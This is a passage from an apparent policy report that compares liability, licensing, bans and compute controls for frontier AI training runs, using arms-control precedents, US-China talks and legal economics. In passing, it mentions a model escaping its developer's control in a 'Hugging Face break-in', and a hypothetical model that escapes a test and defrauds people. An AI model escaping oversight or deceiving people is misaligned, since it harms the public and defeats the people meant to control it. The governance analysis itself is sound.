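| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Regular checks on nuclear material, with wider powers since 1997 | North Korea made plutonium for weapons | Inspectors' samples contradicted its declaration in 1992 | Talks and sanctions; it left in 2003 and still has its weapons |
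| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | None | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme | A scientist defected in 1989 | Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and paid no penalty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Routine visits, and a right to demand short-notice inspections | Syria used chemical weapons after promising to give them up | Attacks killed civilians, and investigators traced them | Sanctions, limited air strikes and the loss of its voting rights |

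The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian drug company. A warning came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and without inspectors the United States could not prove otherwise. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

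The Chemical Weapons Convention has done much better. Its inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. But the inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. By 2025 no member had used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, presumably in part because doing so could harm diplomatic relations.

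The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and gets much of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers down to nine. Scher and colleagues also note its failures: India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Inspectors gained wider powers after the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them until its defeat. Years of sanctions on Iran led to a 2015 deal that limited enrichment, but the United States withdrew in 2018. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The strikes are an awkward precedent for MAIM because they did great damage but also left outsiders knowing less about Iran's programme.

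Inspections clearly improved detection. Inspectors caught North Korea within months, while the Soviet programme went unproven for well over a decade. Inspections had less effect on what happened next, which depended on how badly the government wanted the weapon and what others were prepared to do about it. Most countries gave up chemical weapons fairly easily because their generals saw little use for them against well-equipped armies. North Korea thought its survival was at stake, and sanctions didn't change its mind. Some of the treaties' apparent success may therefore come from countries that would not have built the weapons anyway.

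On this evidence, an AI treaty would need something inspectors can count, and chips are a good candidate. It would also need a right to visit undeclared sites, members willing to use that right, and penalties that no violator can veto.

In other respects, AI is harder to control than these weapons. Governments and companies expect enormous profits from AI, which nobody expected from nerve gas. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five nuclear powers could keep their weapons while the other members agreed not to acquire any, but an AI treaty would have to restrain those leading in AI first. The computation needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of at least three each year, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little in decades. North Korea's bombs have not caused a catastrophe so far, but a single violation of an AI treaty could cause the one the treaty was meant to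 prevent.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have put very little about AI in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, each side published a statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely. The countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese statement calls the technology AI, but the American one calls it "super intelligence." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

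Xi and Trump differed more in their remarks in Washington than in their statements. Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

They met again in Shenzhen in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That is one official's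 spoken account, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

None of this limits a training run, requires an inspection or sets a penalty. An incident channel could still be useful if a model escaped or one side suspected sabotage, because officials could ask questions before they acted. The United States tightened its controls on chips for China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, which does not suggest growing trust.

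China may be more open to restraint than American politicians assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race. Countries that distrust each other may still agree to inspections. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites. But those governments were limiting nuclear weapons they already had in excess, and neither expected to gain a decisive advantage by building a few more.

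### What enforcement requires and how it fails

Outside its own territory, a government needs a limit it can check from abroad, reliable information about its rivals, and a response those rivals believe it will carry out. The response is the weakest part. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a hidden project, and other governments then have a 30 percent chance of doing anything serious about it, the violator faces a 27 percent chance of punishment. If success is worth $10 trillion to the violator, the punishment would have to cost it more than $37 trillion to deter it, which exceeds a year's output of the American economy. Hardly anything short of war could cost a country that much, so stopping the project makes more sense than punishing the violator.

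Other governments would have very little time to respond if a country expelled the inspectors and took over a monitored site. With 10,000 chips, the country would pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days. With 100,000 chips, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. Other governments had almost four years between North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test, and they did not stop it.

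## The same training run under each regime, and how regimes combine

The $40 billion run has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, so its expected harm is $1 trillion. The expected harm under each regime depends on how often a dangerous run still goes ahead. No government has used these regimes against frontier training for long enough to measure their error rates, so most of the rates below are assumptions.

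### How much expected harm remains

Under a penalty for harm, the developer goes ahead with the training run, so all $1 trillion of expected harm remains. The developer expects to pay at most $2 billion, or $20 billion if a warning shot has a 10 percent chance of happening and courts award punitive damages for it.

Under a penalty for breach, whether the developer goes ahead depends on the chance of conviction. On the earlier figures, officials working alone would convict it about 6 percent of the time. Even a fine that took its entire $200 billion would cost it less than $13 billion on average, so it would go ahead. Whistleblowers and embedded assessors would raise the chance of conviction to 39 percent and the average loss to $78 billion, which is enough to deter it.

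Under licensing, suppose the regulator approves one dangerous application in five. The run has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, so its expected harm is $200 billion if nobody trains without a licence. If a quarter of developers skip the application and nobody stops them, the average rises to $400 billion per planned run.

Whether a ban deters the developer depends on how likely officials are to discover the run. Suppose they stop every run they discover before it does harm, so the developer loses the $40 billion. Suppose also that they then have a 63 percent chance of convicting the developer and taking everything it owns. The developer gains by trying only if the chance of discovery is below about 24 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, it goes ahead and $900 billion of expected harm remains, but a 30 percent chance is enough to make it give up, which removes the expected harm.

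Some developers would ignore the threat of punishment, perhaps because they expect to become too powerful for the state to punish. A ban stops them only if officials find the run. If officials find half of such runs, $500 billion of expected harm remains. They would have to find 80 percent for the ban to work as well as the licence.

The effect of compute controls depends on the share of attempts that can still obtain enough chips. If 30 percent can, $300 billion of expected harm remains, and the share must fall to 20 percent to match the licence. Export controls don't reduce the $1 trillion of expected harm for an American developer that already owns its chips. The scale of chip smuggling into China suggests that it would be optimistic to assume almost no leakage.

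### Small changes that reverse the ranking

These regimes also stop safe runs. Suppose each run is worth $200 billion to the developer and everyone else combined, as in the earlier examples, and the licensing office refuses a quarter of safe applications. The refusals lose about $50 billion in benefits per planned run, which brings society's average loss under licensing, including expected harm, to $250 billion. A ban that stops every run loses $200 billion, all in benefits, so it is slightly better than licensing.

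The licence does better than the ban if the ban stops fewer than 94 percent of runs, because each run that escapes the ban carries its full expected harm. The licence also does better than a perfectly enforced ban if the licensing office approves fewer than 15 percent of dangerous applications instead of 20 percent, or if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.75 percent instead of 1 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the ban does better as long as it stops at least 82 percent of runs. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to choose between a ban and a licence from the arithmetic alone.

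The case for acting before the run depends less on the assumptions. With the original error rates, the licence does better than relying on a penalty for harm unless the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 1,600.

The regimes also place the burden of mistakes on different people. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that developers pay for prevention first and typically pass the cost on to consumers. When the law responds only after harm, victims bear that harm first and must seek compensation through a process that may be slow and expensive.

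| Regime | Trigger | What officials or courts must observe | Latest moment to act | Who bears the cost of a mistake | What remains if the regime fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for harm | Damage | The damage, its cause and who is responsible | While the developer can still pay | Victims | Whatever compensation the developer's assets allow |
| Penalty for breach | A broken rule | The breach | While the state can still punish the developer | The public if a dangerous run goes ahead; developers and customers if the rule deters a safe one | Lawsuits over any harm |
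| Ban | A forbidden run, planned or under way | The run's size or another forbidden feature | Before anyone copies the weights | Developers and customers who lose safe runs; the public if a run escapes notice | Prosecution and a search for copies |
| Licensing | An application | The evidence of safety, and whether the run follows the approved plan | Before anyone copies the weights | The developer and customers after a wrong refusal; the public after a wrong approval | Inspectors on site and a detailed file on the run |
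| Compute controls | A sale, transfer or use of chips | How many chips there are, where they are and what they are doing | Before the developer has enough chips, or during the run if officials can shut them down | Everyone who needs chips; the public if enough chips leak | Records of where a large run could take place |

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

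The best argument for liability is that it leaves decisions about precautions to the developer, which usually knows its model better than officials do. But a developer can still lose track of what its model is doing, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in, and officials may know things that no single developer does, such as what has gone wrong at its rivals. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that regulation does better than liability when the regulator knows that the risk is much higher than companies think.

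A developer with $200 billion could pay for only 0.2 percent of a $100 trillion catastrophe, which is a strong reason for regulation. This reason is much weaker for a $1 billion accident, which the developer could pay for in full. A developer might also expect the government to rescue it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). If developers believe him, they have more reason to be careful, but they still could not pay for a catastrophe.

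A developer also has a good chance of escaping a lawsuit. Kaminski notes in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI harms are harder to sue over because they tend to be systemic, their causes are hard to prove, and some are still only risks of future harm. The White House nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts think existing US law may not cover AI agents that act on their own.

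Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts do nothing until someone suffers harm. If the threat of a lawsuit prevented every accident, courts would hear no cases, but a regulator would still have to pay its inspectors. This difference matters less for frontier training because there are so few runs. An office that spent $1 billion a year reviewing ten runs would cost $100 million per run, or 0.25 percent of what the illustrative run is worth to its developer. The cost would matter more if the rule covered thousands of small runs.

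### When liability adds to regulation

Shavell's model also shows when a state should use both. A company chooses how much to spend on care. If it would cause harm h, has assets y and faces a probability q of being sued, it behaves as if the harm were only

q × the smaller of h and y

A regulator can require more care than that, but it cannot tell exactly how dangerous each company is. It therefore sets one standard, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Adding liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower than it otherwise would.

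In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could cost from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the company. A regulator acting alone should set a standard that makes each company spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 each and victims sue 90 percent of the time, the best standard to combine with liability is lower, at $70. If companies have $60,000 each and victims sue half the time, the best standard is $86.12 again. Liability then adds nothing, because no company would choose to spend more than the standard requires.

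Even in that last case, the most dangerous company expects to pay 30 percent of the harm it causes. The illustrative developer would pay at most 0.2 percent of the harm from a $100 trillion catastrophe, even if someone were certain to sue. The share below which liability stops helping depends on the example's assumptions, but 0.2 percent is very probably below it. A regulator should therefore set its standard for catastrophic risk as if lawsuits did not exist. It can rely more on liability for accidents whose damages the developer could pay.

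Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give another reason to combine the two, which applies even if companies can pay in full and victims always sue. Under negligence law, a company has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care a court will demand. A company that is very uncertain tends to take too little care, while one that is only slightly uncertain tends to take too much, because a little extra spending greatly reduces its risk of losing in court.

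For example, suppose a $4 billion precaution would cut the expected damage from a model from $10 billion to $5 billion. The developer thinks a court would be 50 percent likely to find it careless without the precaution and 48 percent likely with it. The precaution would therefore cut its expected liability from $5 billion to $2.4 billion, and this $2.6 billion saving is less than the precaution's cost.

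A minimum safety rule can change that decision, even if it requires less than this precaution. In the model, the developer knows that no court will accept less care than the rule requires, so it has less hope of a lenient verdict. If the two probabilities rose to 83 and 80 percent, the precaution would save about $4.3 billion and the developer would buy it. Kolstad and his co-authors conclude that the minimum should generally be lower than the ideal level of care, because liability provides the remaining incentive. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, completed the proof by adding one mild assumption.

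This is a good argument for combining basic safety rules with liability for ordinary AI accidents, but it does not justify a low standard for training runs that could be catastrophic. Kolstad and his co-authors suggest using regulation alone when a lawsuit has no chance of success, as may happen when a harm is so new that people only suspect it could be catastrophic.

Liability also gives developers little incentive to do safety research that helps every developer. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil calls this a public good problem because a developer that pays for such research gets only part of the benefit, and so does too little of it even if it is liable for all the harm its own models cause. A licence could require developers to fund such research or share their results.

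### A licence backed by penalties and chip records

Licensing, penalties and chip records work well together because each makes the others easier to enforce. Suppose again that a quarter of developers expect a refusal and would rather train without applying. If nobody stops them, $400 billion of expected harm remains per planned run. If chip records let officials find and stop 60 percent of the unlicensed runs, the figure falls to $250 billion.

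The records also make the threat of a penalty credible. At the earlier 10 percent chance of discovery, a developer that trained without a licence would still gain about $23 billion on average, even if a conviction took all its assets. At a 60 percent chance, it would lose about $60 billion on average. If that prospect persuaded 19 in 20 developers to apply for a licence, the remaining expected harm would fall to $210 billion.

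Licensing in turn makes prosecution easier, because prosecutors only have to prove that a run was above the threshold and had no approval, not that it was dangerous. Inspectors who know which large runs are licensed can also concentrate on clusters without a licensed run.

Better enforcement cannot reduce the harm much below $200 billion, because the regulator's own mistakes would still leave that much. To reduce it further, the regulator needs better tests or a stricter standard. The combination is also weaker than it looks if its checks rely on the same source of information. A developer that supplies both the license application and the chip logs could get past both checks with the same false account, so officials should get at least some of their records elsewhere.

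### A licence that shields its holder from liability

A licence can also weaken liability if it protects the developer from lawsuits. Shavell notes that companies generally remain liable even if they obey safety regulations, and Kolstad and his co-authors say that no court accepts compliance as a complete defence to negligence. Legislatures can change this by statute.

Illinois considered doing so for AI. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. PPC Land reports that critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a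 federal agency. Publishing documents is a much weaker condition than a licence, because no official has to find the model safe.

For a $100 trillion catastrophe, this shield would make little difference to the developer's incentives, since it would remove at most $2 billion of expected liability from the $40 billion run. It would weaken them more for accidents costing $1 billion to $200 billion, where the developer could pay and liability works best. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a $50 billion accident, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the developer would buy the precaution because it cuts expected liability by $1.25 billion, but the shield would remove that saving.

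Shielding licensed developers from negligence suits would also discourage them from acting on what they learn after approval. If a developer's staff discovered a danger that the regulator had missed, fixing it would cost money, and the developer would face no risk of a negligence suit for leaving it alone. The regulator's mistake would then be more likely to lead to an accident. Developers would also have more reason to lobby for easier licensing, because a licence would protect them in court as well as let them train.

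The best case for a shield is much narrower. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers choose to have a government-licensed private body certify their safety practices and audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue them over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier revoked it.

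Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers do not have to compensate victims when a customer uses the service to commit fraud. He argues that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable, so ordinary liability could make a developer responsible for an enormous range of other people's acts. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if it was not the most to blame. And tort law is an expensive way to compensate victims. He cites estimates that only about half the money awarded reaches them, compared with 85 percent under the federal vaccine injury programme.

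These are reasonable arguments for limiting liability when a customer misuses a carefully made model. They don't apply to a dangerous training run, and Ball does not claim they do. He writes that OpenAI could, and probably should, be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people. The Hugging Face break-in 15 months later involved a similar escape, though the offence was different. His scheme is also voluntary, so it would not stop a developer that preferred to train without a certificate and risk being sued.

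The Illinois bill has stalled. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, and the state senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee in May. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

Congress could still partly shield developers from liability by overriding state law, which is the basis for most American tort claims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If the final wording left victims free to sue under state law, the duty of care and the blocking power could reinforce each other. If it stopped those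 lawsuits without letting victims sue under federal law, developers would have less reason to do more than the federal standard required.
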